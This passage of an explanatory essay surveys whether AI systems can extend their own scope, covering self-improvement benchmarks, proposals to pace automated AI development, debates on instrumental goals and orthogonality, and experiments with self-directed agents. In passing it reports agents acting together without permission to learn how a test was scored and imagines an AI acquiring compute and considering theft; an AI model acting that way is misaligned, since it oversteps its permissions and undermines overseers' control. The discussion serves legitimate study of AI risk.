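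A clear measure to improve makes progress possible but doesn't guarantee it. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs of a contest to train a small language model faster. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7 per cent of the gap to the human record over 8.7 days. Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a harder test, in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing, they reached at most 15 per cent of the paper's gain. Both tests had a clear number to improve, but the speed contest may suit agents better because many small changes can add up, whereas the paper's gain came from a particular idea. One paper is not enough to tell how general the result is.

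Much research has no such number. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report from *Nature*, describes an experiment by Sayash Kapoor's group at Princeton. The group gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 for computing, and asked it to write its own papers. The agent ran hundreds of experiments, reviewed the literature competently and noticed its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, judged its own work too leniently and left much of its time unused. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers gave the agent's papers 2 and 1 out of 6. They may have favoured their own approach, and some experts blamed the scaffold. Still, the failures fit what Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call a growing chasm between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

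The next general model falls between the two. A developer can measure its perplexity or its skill at repairing code, but no single score measures whether it is a better assistant or a safe one. An agent that optimised only the available scores could produce a model that does well on them but badly elsewhere, as the specialists in PostTrainBench presumably would. People therefore still have to decide which scores to trust and when the model is good enough.

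### Proposals to slow the loop

If each model helps to build the next, progress could become too fast for people to check. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight and proposed a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including Amodei's and that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories argue that society may need more time to deal with new risks, but that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of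 automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they are asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

In September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety went further, calling on the companies in a letter to agree on a pacing framework immediately, without waiting for the federal government (New York State Assembly, 2026).

One way to pace development would be to require a wait before a much stronger model may help build the next one. A fixed wait would have little effect at first if development is slow, but more as it speeds up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that successive generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months to build because each model speeds up work on the next. A 2.5-month wait would stretch the first interval from 12 to 14.5 months, about a fifth longer, and the last from 1.5 to 4 months. However fast the models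 become, no generation could follow another in under 2.5 months, so evaluators would have at least that long to examine each one. To apply the rule only to much stronger models, companies and regulators would first need to agree on how to measure strength.

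## Where the aim to learn something new comes from

In almost every experiment so far, people chose the ability the system was supposed to gain. They gave it a game, a benchmark or a model to train, and the system looked for ways to do better. A system that extends its scope on its own initiative also needs an aim to learn something new. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020), Jebari and Lundborg argue that a specialised system cannot produce this aim itself, using AlphaZero as their main example.

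### Two ways of wanting to win

The argument starts from a widely held philosophical account in which an agent acts on beliefs and desires together. More accurate beliefs do not determine what the agent desires, just as a better map does not determine a traveller's destination. A desire here is only a disposition to do whatever the agent believes will bring about a particular outcome. Jebari and Lundborg attribute desires to a machine when this helps to predict its behaviour, without claiming that it feels anything.

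Their first premise is that desires differ in productivity, meaning how many kinds of situation they can direct action in. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad, and in another place it would produce a different desire. On their account, AlphaZero's desire is to get the pieces on a digital chessboard into a winning position, which can direct action only on that board. A desire to win chess matches would be more productive. A system with that desire and enough knowledge of the world would try to persuade people to play against it.

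Next, they argue that new desires have to come from old ones, because observing the world can correct a belief but cannot by itself create a desire. Someone who believes it is raining can check by looking out of the window, but nothing they see there will make them want rain unless they already want something that rain would help with.

The last premise is that a desire never produces one more productive than itself. AlphaZero's desire for a winning position can produce a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but a desire to move that pawn could not produce the desire to win. If the premises are all true, a specialised system stays specialised however well it plays. Jebari and Lundborg use this argument against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that agent-like behaviour might "emerge spontaneously" from a powerful search process.

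They are right about AlphaZero, but its list of moves is enough to explain why. Even if AlphaZero acquired the desire to win matches, it would have no move that contacts an opponent. An agent with an equally narrow desire but many more available actions is a harder case for the argument. Suppose someone tells a language-model agent with a command line to reach a winning position on one particular digital board. This desire is almost identical to AlphaZero's, yet it could lead the agent to search the web, install Stockfish and write a program to connect it to the board. The number of situations in which a desire can direct action evidently depends on what the agent can believe and do.

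Jebari and Lundborg could reply that the instruction must have been productive, since it produced so much. That would defend the premise by making it true by definition. But then nobody could tell how productive a machine's desire is from the desire alone, and a system's desires could become more productive simply because it learned more or got new tools.

They do consider a similar objection, in which a robot lawnmower learns that sticks get in its way and decides to remove the tree that drops them. They answer that people describe machines' aims too generously. A robot vacuum cleaner follows rules such as changing direction when it bumps into something, which usually leaves the floor clean, but it does not try to clean the room. This was a fair description of most household robots in 2020, but it does not fit a system that takes instructions in ordinary language and acts on their meaning.

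### Aims that training puts there

An early reply to the paper disputes the premise that desires come only from other desires, because no AI could then have acquired its first one. The reply distinguishes two ways a new aim can arise. An agent can work out that something would help it reach an aim it already has, which makes the new aim an instrumental goal. Or something can change the agent itself. A network with random weights has no aim of winning at the video game *StarCraft*, but after enough training it plays as if it had one. The training program produced that aim by adjusting the weights, without any reasoning by the network.

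Whether such an aim comes from inside or outside the agent depends on what counts as the agent. AlphaZero's aim of winning came from outside if AlphaZero is only the network, but from within if AlphaZero also includes the program that trains the network. The same choice determined whether SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's game-playing agent, or another program had found SIMA 2's weakness. The reply points out that Bostrom's own example was an evolutionary search, which is also a process that changes candidate systems. Jebari and Lundborg accept that natural selection gave animals productive desires, but they count it as an external force, "a kind of 'programmer'". Once they allow this, their conclusion rules out much less than it seems to, because almost every modern AI system is produced by some kind of training process.

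Training does not make every system general. AlphaZero's training rewarded only game results, and more of it would just have produced a better player. The reply is that general agency might develop if the training environment is complex enough. Language models have trained in such an environment. They learn to predict text written by people with all sorts of aims, and predicting it well requires some grasp of how people pursue those aims. Later training rewards them for carrying out many kinds of requests.

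*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) draws the line differently from Jebari and Lundborg. It defines an autonomous system as one that pursues goals it was given, and an agent as one that can also develop new goals while pursuing them. OpenClaw did something like this when it received a voice message it could not read and set about getting it transcribed. The new goal came from the old one, as Jebari and Lundborg require, but pursuing it still added to what the agent could do.

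### What a measure of intelligence leaves out

Jebari and Lundborg call AlphaZero superintelligent with regard to its one goal. According to the same reply, the published version of their paper supports this by misquoting a definition of intelligence from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. The original definition refers to the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", but the misquotation changes "goals" to "its goals". With "its" added, a rock whose only goal is to behave like a rock would be superintelligent, because it would achieve that goal almost everywhere.

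Legg and Hutter also give the definition a mathematical form:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could produce and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, so simpler environments count for more.

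Suppose there are only two environments, with shortest programs of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that gets the full reward in the second and nothing in the first scores 1/32, or about 0.03. A generalist that gets half the reward in both scores 0.5 × (1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.08. AlphaZero scores poorly by this measure because it excels in only a handful of environments and is useless in the rest.

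Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure is only asymptotically computable, so a program can approach its value but never finish calculating it. This makes a practical test hard to build. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the measure's reliance on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, as the reason to give simple environments more weight.

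In Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, each environment supplies the reward and with it the goal, which is the most important feature for self-extension. They chose this deliberately, because an agent with a built-in goal would be limited to that goal. But it means an agent could have a very high score without ever choosing anything to pursue. They also quote an older definition from the psychologist H. Woodrow, "the capacity to acquire capacity", which is closer to self-extension but doesn't explain why an agent would use the capacity either.

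### Leaving the board

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, ask how a system with a fixed goal could start to consider anything outside its task. They examine the argument that a superintelligent AI might endanger humanity while pursuing some arbitrary goal. In Steve Omohundro's version, a computer with the goal of maximising its chess performance realises that more computing power, a supply of electricity and its own survival would all help, and begins to pursue them.

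Müller and Cannon object that an actual chess program has no information about electricity. To recognize that electricity matters to chess, it would have to go outside what they call the frame of chess moves. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that moving between frames in this way is a mark of general intelligence. They then ask why a system that can recognize that staying switched on matters for winning at Go could not also recognize that some things matter more than winning at Go. Those who warn of the danger seem to assume that it can do the first but not the second, a distinction Müller and Cannon find arbitrary.

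Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a system can expand its means without limit while still serving the same goal. He separates final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which serve the final ones. Buying electricity for the chess computer is an instrumental goal, and so is every other step in Omohundro's story. Reflecting on the final goal is different because it requires a standard for comparing goals. A system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider protecting ecosystems instead. Since it still has the paperclip goal when it compares the two, it would judge them by which leads to more paperclips, and would almost always keep the goal it has.

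In Häggström's account, the system can think about ethics. It can consider the claim that killing people is bad, and it may fully understand what people mean by this. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false, and a more intelligent system is better at rejecting false claims. He allows an exception for bargains and threats. A more powerful AI might offer the paperclip maker a mountain of paperclips if it adopts a new goal, and accepting would produce more paperclips than refusing.

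He also concedes that his answer could fail. The paperclip maker might change its goal if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström doubts that all of this is true but does not rule it out. He admits some circularity in assuming that a system can have a stable final goal, since that is part of what he is defending.

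Häggström's answer to the narrower question of how a system comes to widen its scope seems right. An agent that fetches a chess engine in order to win needs enough knowledge of the world to see that an engine would help, but it doesn't need a new final goal. Müller and Cannon are right that fetching the engine takes an ability AlphaZero lacks, but the ability to find better means does not by itself give an agent a reason to change its final goals. In August 2026, for example, the evaluator METR reported that agents in a security test had acted together without permission, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

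### A task given in words

Both sides in that exchange discuss a system with one exact goal, such as a number to maximise, but a language-model agent has to work out what it is supposed to do from the user's request, the scaffold's instructions and whatever habits its training left. The text it learned from often contains the kind of thought that Müller and Cannon say the argument rules out, such as that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. Changing one sentence of a chess test made GPT-6 Astra largely stop using an engine. The same agent could both find new means to its goal and consider whether it was supposed to use them.

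Suppose a user tells such an agent to win as many games as it can on a chess site this month. The instruction is productive in Jebari and Lundborg's sense. It can lead the agent to look up its rating, analyse its losses and search for an engine, or to study openings if the site forbids engines. These aims all derive from the user's request, so the premise that desires come from earlier desires holds within the task. The premise doesn't confine the agent much, because the request is so broad. It fails for the agent's history, since the disposition to follow requests came from training rather than from an earlier desire.

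The claim that a narrow desire cannot produce a wider one matters least here, because the agent does not start with a narrow desire. Jebari and Lundborg anticipated such a case with Iron Ore AI, an imagined machine with limited intelligence and the very broad aim of producing iron, which becomes dangerous as it learns more. They thought that only someone who wanted a general agent would build it, and that nothing like it existed yet. Companies later set out to build general agents, so their view of who would build such a machine was a reasonable forecast. The argument gives little reassurance about the systems that resulted.

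A request to win chess games for a month gives an agent no reason to learn shogi after the month ends. To have such a reason, the agent would need an aim that outlasts the task, such as being as useful as possible to its user or simply learning more. Developers can supply such an aim, and several have built systems around one.

### Absolute Zero sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train a language model on problems it invents itself. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input for it. The computer runs the program to get the output, so no person has to provide the answer. As solver, the model then receives the problem with one part missing.

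Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and reverses the order. With the input 1, 2, 3 it returns 6, 4, 2. The solver may have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives a known output, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. In the third case, the computer tests the solver's program on examples the solver has not seen.

The solver's reward is for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how hard the problem turns out to be. The solver tries each problem several times, and if s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer receives

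r = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1.

The solver has nothing more to learn from a problem it always gets right, and if it never gets a problem right, it has no successful attempt to learn from. The rewards below assume eight attempts per problem, a number chosen for illustration.

| Attempts that succeed | Share s | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
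| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues say that this favours problems of moderate difficulty, although the largest reward in the table goes to a problem that the solver got right only once. Their description is roughly true on average, because the proposer cannot know in advance how the attempts will go. If the solver has a chance p of success on each attempt, the expected reward with eight attempts is

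(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

The subtracted term is the chance that all eight attempts fail, in which case the proposer gets nothing. The proposer's average reward is 0.29 for a problem with a 5 per cent chance of success, 0.50 for one with a 50 per cent chance, and 0.65, about the maximum, for one with a 26 per cent chance. So the proposer does best with problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. With more attempts per problem, the best problems would be harder.

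The training began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say even this was unnecessary. A coding model with seven billion weights improved its average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points better than the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems collected by people. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had trained only on small programs. Some of this gain may come from better use of mathematics from its original training text.

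The method helped some models more than others. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively. Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion weights, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from a method that used problems collected by people. Llama 3.1 also occasionally produced reasoning that the researchers found alarming, and they call for more work on safety in this kind of training.

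Absolute Zero goes beyond AlphaZero by letting the model choose what to practise as well as how to play. But people decided that the model should learn, fixed the three types of problem and wrote the reward. They also required the programs to give the same output when run again, and banned certain packages that might damage the machine. Under these rules, the model could invent a puzzle about a chess position, but it could not decide to learn to play against an opponent instead, or decide that it had practised enough.

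### GenericAgent practises when idle

GenericAgent, an agent system from April 2026, chooses which skills to add to its library while nobody is using it. A small script checks at regular intervals whether the agent should explore. By default it sends the agent a fixed message every six minutes, telling it to consult its procedure for exploration. If there is no list of tasks waiting, the agent looks through its stored skills, which it sorts into categories, and scores possible new tasks by

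S = 0.3B + 0.2D + 0.3U + 0.2I.

B, for breadth, favours categories with few skills. D, for depth, favours improving skills that the agent uses often. U is the expected usefulness of the task and I is how novel it is, and the language model estimates both on a scale from 1 to 10. The first two come from counts:

B = 10 × max(0, 1 − n / (m + 1)) and D = 10 × u / (u_max + 1).

Here n is the number of skills in the category, and m is the average number of skills per category. The variable u is the number of times the agent has used the skill, and u_max is the value of u for its most-used skill.

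Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average category has four skills. The agent has one skill in the games category and six in the data-handling category. It has used its most-used skill, which cleans up spreadsheets, nine times.

| Possible task | B | D | U | I | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to analyse chess games | 8 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 5.3 |
| Improve the spreadsheet skill | 0 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 4.6 |

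The agent would learn to analyse chess games, even though it rates the spreadsheet task as more useful, because the games category is nearly empty. Its task list must also cover at least four categories, so it would probably work on spreadsheets or something similar too. It then searches for tools, tries a solution in a temporary folder, writes a report and adds the skill to its library. It also documents failed attempts so that it doesn't repeat them.

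The system can adjust the weights when a high or low score wrongly predicts how much the agent will use a skill. If a task scored above 8 but the agent used the resulting skill fewer than three times in 30 days, the system reduces the weight of whichever dimension dominated the score by a tenth. If a task scored below 5 but the agent used the skill more than five times, it raises that weight by a tenth. The chess task in the example scored 5.3, so the weights would stay the same even if the agent never used the skill again. GenericAgent's developers describe the rule as preliminary and say they don't yet have enough long-term data to show that it works.

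This comes close to the earlier example of an agent that installs a chess engine when no request is pending. GenericAgent can identify a gap in its library, decide to fill it and keep the result without a user asking for that skill. But it does so because of a timer and a message that people wrote. The formula also reflects the developers' view that breadth matters more than depth in a good library. The agent can change the weights a little, but the developers chose the four factors.

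### Finding tasks worth learning

Counting skills per category doesn't show whether a new skill is worth having. A robot could keep learning to kick a ball into a goal from slightly different positions forever. Each task would be new and learnable, but learning more of them would soon be pointless. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to judge which tasks are interesting, on the theory that these models have learned from text what people find interesting.

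OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of tasks that simulated robots have learned and tasks they have failed. It then repeats the following steps.

1. It picks a task from the archive at random, finds the most similar ones, and has a language model propose a new task that builds on them.
2. A language model writes the task as a program, including the simulated world, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. If the program has errors, it gets up to five tries to correct them.
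3. Another check compares the task with its closest relatives in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different.
4. A robot trains on the task by reinforcement learning.
5. A success detector decides whether the robot has learned it, and the task goes into the archive as a success or, after repeated attempts, as a failure.

For a task such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, the program has to build the bridge, move its segments, reward progress and stop when the robot falls off. The reward matters as much as the world, because with the same ball and moving target, one reward can train the robot to hit the target and another to steer the ball around it.

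AlphaZero's developers had to supply the rules and the reward for each game, but here the software writes both. The robot has much less freedom than AlphaZero, with only six actions. It can move forwards or backwards, turn either way, jump or do nothing. So the system can keep inventing tasks, but always for the same simple body. Faldor and colleagues also restricted it to one physics simulator, supplied the first few tasks and wrote the instructions that define "interesting". They hope a later version will remove the simulator restriction by installing other simulators or writing new ones.

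Aims written in plain language make this kind of system possible. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) explains that earlier research on curiosity mostly gave a system internal rewards for individual actions, whereas a language model can state a whole goal and then work towards it. The paper describes an agent that takes requests and feedback from a user but sets its own tasks. It notes that such agents are still limited by how they are built, even if they appear to choose freely.

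### Agents left with nothing to do

All three systems have instructions to look for something to learn. Other researchers have left agents running without a task and recorded what the agents did.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models of the time, three runs each. He told the agents that they had no task and could do what they wanted. They could store notes in a memory and message a human operator, who wrote only in reply. Each run lasted ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle the agent left itself a note to read in the next.

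In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. In four it ran experiments on its own behaviour, and in the other seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. Which of these it did depended largely on the model. The agent pursued projects in all six runs with GPT-5 and o3, and wrote philosophy in all three with Claude Opus 4.1. Szeider attributes these tendencies to training and does not take them as signs of self-awareness.

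In one of the o3 runs, the agent chose to study ant colonies, devised a search algorithm in which simulated ants also leave a warning scent, and wrote a program to test it. It had no way to run the program, so it reasoned through the code instead, predicted the result and found four bugs. Asking the operator for a way to run code would have been an obvious next step, but no agent in any of the 18 runs asked for more capabilities.

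That is direct but limited evidence against self-extension without a task. Nothing in the set-up suggested that more tools were available, so an agent could reasonably have assumed that its tools were fixed. Ten cycles is a short time, and the instructions were not neutral, since they described the agent as designed for exploration and told it to actively choose what to explore.

Agents did much less when given plainer instructions. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) placed ten models in simulated public-service workplaces, such as a hospital planning its staffing or a city deciding how to spend a budget. Each workplace was a folder of records with problems that an attentive colleague could have found and dealt with. The agents could read and write files and run restricted Python code for up to 50 turns. In 1,800 runs, the only instruction was "Do what you want", "You have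 no assigned task" or a request to explore and decide what to do.

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Wrote nothing and went on until the limit | 80.3% |
| Read the files, wrote nothing and stopped | 2.7% |
| Wrote only generic filler | 6.3% |
| Wrote something that agreed with the records | 9.3% |
| Wrote something that contradicted the records | 1.4% |

The agents almost always read the records, and often reread them. By a broader count, which includes any document or task the agent chose itself, 18.7 per cent of runs produced something. When the agents were told to write a short summary, 86.0 per cent of runs did. So most of the models could write a file but did not do so without a specific request.

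In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask for one, so these runs counted as inaction. That seems harsh, because a new hospital employee should probably ask before rearranging the staffing. An agent that doesn't act on its own may be showing good judgement about what it has permission to do.

The models also differed greatly. Gemma 3, a small model from Google, produced nothing in any open-ended run. Apertus, a small open model, produced something in 90 per cent of them, though much of it was filler, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced something in 32 per cent. Most of the ten models were small or more than a year old, and a later test suggests that this may matter a lot. When the instruction was "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", most models behaved much as they had before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had replaced Sonnet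 4, worked on at least one of the hidden problems in 87 per cent of its runs. In 35 per cent of its runs, it also wrote something that contradicted the records.

Kozachek and Srivastava kept the folders static so that only the agent's own choices could explain what it did. In ordinary use, a new message or a failed program often gives an agent a reason to act, so an agent that responds to such events will look passive in a static folder. No agent in either study had both a network connection and permission to install software, so neither study could have shown an agent fetching a chess engine for some future game. Testing for that would require giving an agent both, along with a record of games it had lost, without asking it to do anything about them.

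## What the missing behaviour of 2020 did and did not show

Neither AlphaZero nor GPT-3 ever fetched a program to do something it did badly. Two inferences use this missing behaviour as evidence, and how good that evidence is depends on what a system with the ability would have done in the same position. One inference is that the systems lacked general intelligence, since a capable person who cannot do a job usually finds some way to get it done. The other is that the danger some researchers saw in general AI was remote, since the most impressive systems of the time never went beyond their tasks.

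### How much silence is worth

AlphaZero's scope was fixed as built, and nobody needs probabilities to say so. The uncertain question is whether a system could extend its scope if someone gave it the means to act. Call this ability A, and let S (for silence) be the observation that the system made no attempt. Bayes' rule gives

P(A | S) = P(S | A) · P(A) / [P(S | A) · P(A) + P(S | not A) · P(not A)].

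Suppose an observer initially gives A a probability of 0.3. A system without the ability never shows it, so P(S | not A) is 1. The probability of A after observing S then depends on how often a system with the ability would still not show it. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Situation | Chance of silence despite the ability | Probability of the ability after one silent trial | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
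| No way to act | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A computer but no reason to use it | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| A computer and a good reason | 0.2 | 0.08 | below 0.001 |

In the first row, the probability that the system has the ability is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7) = 0.3, so the observer has learned nothing. In the third row, it is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.7) = 0.08, so the observer should now think the ability unlikely. AlphaZero belongs in the first row no matter how many millions of games it plays, and so does GPT-3 when it comes to installing software.

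The last column assumes that the five trials are independent, but they may not be. After Phan and colleagues reworded their chess test, Claude Fable 5.1 stopped using the engine altogether. Someone who saw only the reworded test would have counted 20 games without engine use, even though the model could use an engine. The result was presumably the same in all 20 games because of how the model interpreted its instructions, so together they provided little more evidence than one game would have.

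Seeing a system do something is much stronger evidence about its abilities than not seeing it do so, because a system without an ability has almost no chance of displaying it. One genuine case is therefore nearly enough to show that the ability exists. When OpenClaw found its own way to transcribe a voice message, that episode was better evidence about what agents can do than years in which no chatbot had tried.

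GPT-3 could act only by writing text. If a user had asked it how to beat a grandmaster, a reply that mentioned chess engines would have shown that it knew of a suitable means. More direct evidence of its limits was that it could not reverse the letters of a word even after a hundred examples, and that it kept nothing once its context ended. Tests like these made it reasonable in 2020 to doubt that GPT-3 could extend itself, but the fact that it never downloaded anything was not further evidence.

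### Richards and Byrnes

In 2022 Blake Richards, a neuroscience and AI researcher at McGill University and the Montreal institute Mila, gave a different reason to doubt that AI could be general. On the podcast *The Inside View*, he relied on the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no learning algorithm outperforms all others across all tasks. Any algorithm must therefore be good at some things and bad at others, or mediocre at everything. He concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mathematically impossible if it means a system that is good at literally anything.

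Richards knew that the theorem covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody wants done. For the tasks people care about, he claimed only an intuition, not a proof, that developers would have to decide where a system should "place its bets". He accepted that a system could be as general as a human, perhaps somewhat more so. But he did not believe that any one system would fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about a visit from someone's grandmother.

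In *Response to Blake Richards*, Steven Byrnes (2022), who works on the safety of brain-like AI, answered that Richards was picturing a fancier version of GPT or of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's folded shape. Byrnes had in mind a system as general as a competent person. If asked to fold proteins without knowing how, it would download AlphaFold. If AlphaFold didn't exist, it would start reading papers and textbooks and set about inventing it.

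Byrnes then put the words "building a system for" in front of each task on Richards's list, which makes the list look much less impossible. Skill at directing traffic doesn't help with protein folding, but working out what kind of system would do a job, and then building it, takes much the same expertise whatever the job is. Byrnes imagined giving the mathematician John von Neumann a computing cluster, the relevant literature and 30 years for each project. He suggests von Neumann might have built a leading protein-folding system, a robot traffic guard or a factory for new materials, but admits that he doesn't know, so the example shows at most that the idea isn't outlandish.

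Much of this disagreement is about whether to assess a system by the tasks it can already do, as Richards did, or by the tasks it could come to do, as Byrnes did. Richards also raised an intermediate possibility, that an AI might work like a society, which is good at many things because its specialists call on one another. He wondered whether anyone should call that an AGI. Byrnes said he absolutely would, particularly if the system could build new tools when its existing ones fell short.

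Byrnes's protein example conflates downloading AlphaFold with inventing it. An agent that downloads AlphaFold has to know that the program exists and get it working, and by 2025 agents could install research software of comparable difficulty. Inventing AlphaFold requires finding a method that nobody has yet found. A system could be excellent at installing existing software and poor at inventing new methods, and the evidence since 2022 is much stronger for the first ability.

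In a comment under his post, Byrnes also rejected a version of the inference about danger, which holds that GPT-3 is fairly general and therefore an AGI, that GPT-3 is harmless, and that AGI is therefore harmless. He called this a quarrel about words. The systems that worried him would pursue a project as a very able person does, seeking whatever the project needed. An AI told to invent a better solar cell might conclude that it needed more computing power, then that it needed money to rent it, and then consider stealing the money. GPT-3's harmlessness was no evidence about such a system, because GPT-3 could not have rented a computer.

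### What the theorem excludes

*The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* (Byrnes, 2022) explains the theorem with dice. If someone rolls a die to choose the output for each possible input, learning some of the outputs doesn't help you guess the others.

For example, with three inputs and two possible outputs, 0 and 1, there are 2³ = 8 possible functions. Suppose a learner finds that the first two outputs are both 0. Two functions fit, one whose third output is 0 and one whose third output is 1, and they are equally likely, so any guess has an even chance of being right. The same is true after any other pair of observations, so on average every learner does equally well on the input it hasn't seen.

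The result depends on all eight functions being equally likely. Suppose instead that the two constant functions, which give the same output every time, have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. After two zeros, the probability of a third is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

A learner that expects patterns to continue now beats one that doesn't.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) illustrates how odd the equal-likelihood assumption is. Under it, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. It also shows that among all strings of n bits, at most a fraction 2^(1−k) have a description k or more bits shorter than the string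 itself. For k = 20 that is at most one string in 524,288, so nearly every "task" the theorem averages over is noise, with no pattern for any learner to find.

A more modest limit remains even without that assumption. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) explains that every learner fails on some task at which another learner succeeds. One such task is to predict a stream of bits in which each bit is the opposite of the learner's prediction. The learner is always wrong, but a program that runs a copy of the learner and reverses its answers is always right. Someone could then build a new stream to defeat that program.

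An agent that can extend itself is still subject to this limit. If computers run both the agent and everything it might fetch or write, the whole is still one procedure, and there is some stream on which it fails. Richards was therefore right that nothing can be good at everything. But protein folding does not adapt to contradict an agent's predictions, and the theorem gives no reason to doubt that one system could handle every item on his list.

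### Drexler's services

The inference from missing behaviour also assumes that if AI widens its scope, some particular system must be seen doing it. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), before GPT-3 existed. He agreed that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, but denied that any single agent has to contain it. In his account, developing a capability means building a system that has it, and the builder need not change. A collection of AI services could include one that develops new services.

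Suppose a user asks a collection of AI services for chess lessons, and none of them plays chess. One service interprets the request and another proposes a design. A third trains a chess network, a fourth tests it against opponents of known strength, and a fifth deploys it and watches for complaints. The next user who wants a lesson can get one immediately. The collection can now do something it could not do before, although each of the five services did only its usual job and none extended its own scope.

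According to Drexler, the belief that very rapid progress must wait for self-improving agents had "encouraged skepticism and complacency". He argued that if AI can automate any human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research, and each improvement then speeds up the next. This does not require an agent that rewrites itself, so the absence of such agents is no reason for reassurance.

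People still have a large part in Drexler's scheme. The collection develops new services in response to human demand, so its users must notice what is needed and do much of the deciding. In 2019 he also expected that researchers would, for some time, continue to define what automated searches should search through. That expectation has held up fairly well, since the experiments of 2026 still depend heavily on a score that people have chosen.

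Companies separate development from use, much as he described, but other parts of the scheme have held up less well. He expected translation, aircraft design and computer security to come from largely distinct systems, whereas one general model now does many such jobs. He also argued that general-purpose agents would offer no unique and substantial value over a good set of services. Companies have built them anyway, perhaps because one general model was easier to make than hundreds of specialised ones.

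### Two forecasts from 2022

A reader who replied to Byrnes in 2022 thought GPT was closer to being general than Byrnes did. The reader had given it the start of a report on identifying what a protein from a horse virus does. GPT continued the report by naming two real tools for analysing proteins, though it had run neither. According to the reader, it could often choose a suitable tool, suggest a search for the instructions and, with some examples, write the command. The only step it was "flatly unable to do at all" was using the tool. The reader would not have been surprised if a bigger GPT, with training in tool use and some clever prompts, had just made it over the threshold for generality.

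This was a good forecast, since scaffolds supplied the missing step and models can now fetch software and use it. Like the first row of the table, it also explains GPT's silence by the lack of any means to act. But the reader's list began after somebody already knew that a tool was needed, so it left out recognising the need, and later tests found models poor at recognising when their own work was bad. The reader came close to this elsewhere in the comment, saying that the only thing that made them a general intelligence was the ability to notice that they needed more training data and then get it.

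Byrnes replied that he expected future language models to be "moderately useful", as computers, Zoom and GitHub are now. He did not think they would do much to change the problem that worried him, that someone would eventually build an agent comparable to von Neumann. The exception was that programmers with new insights might turn language models into something more like that agent, in which case he expected the models to become comparably dangerous.

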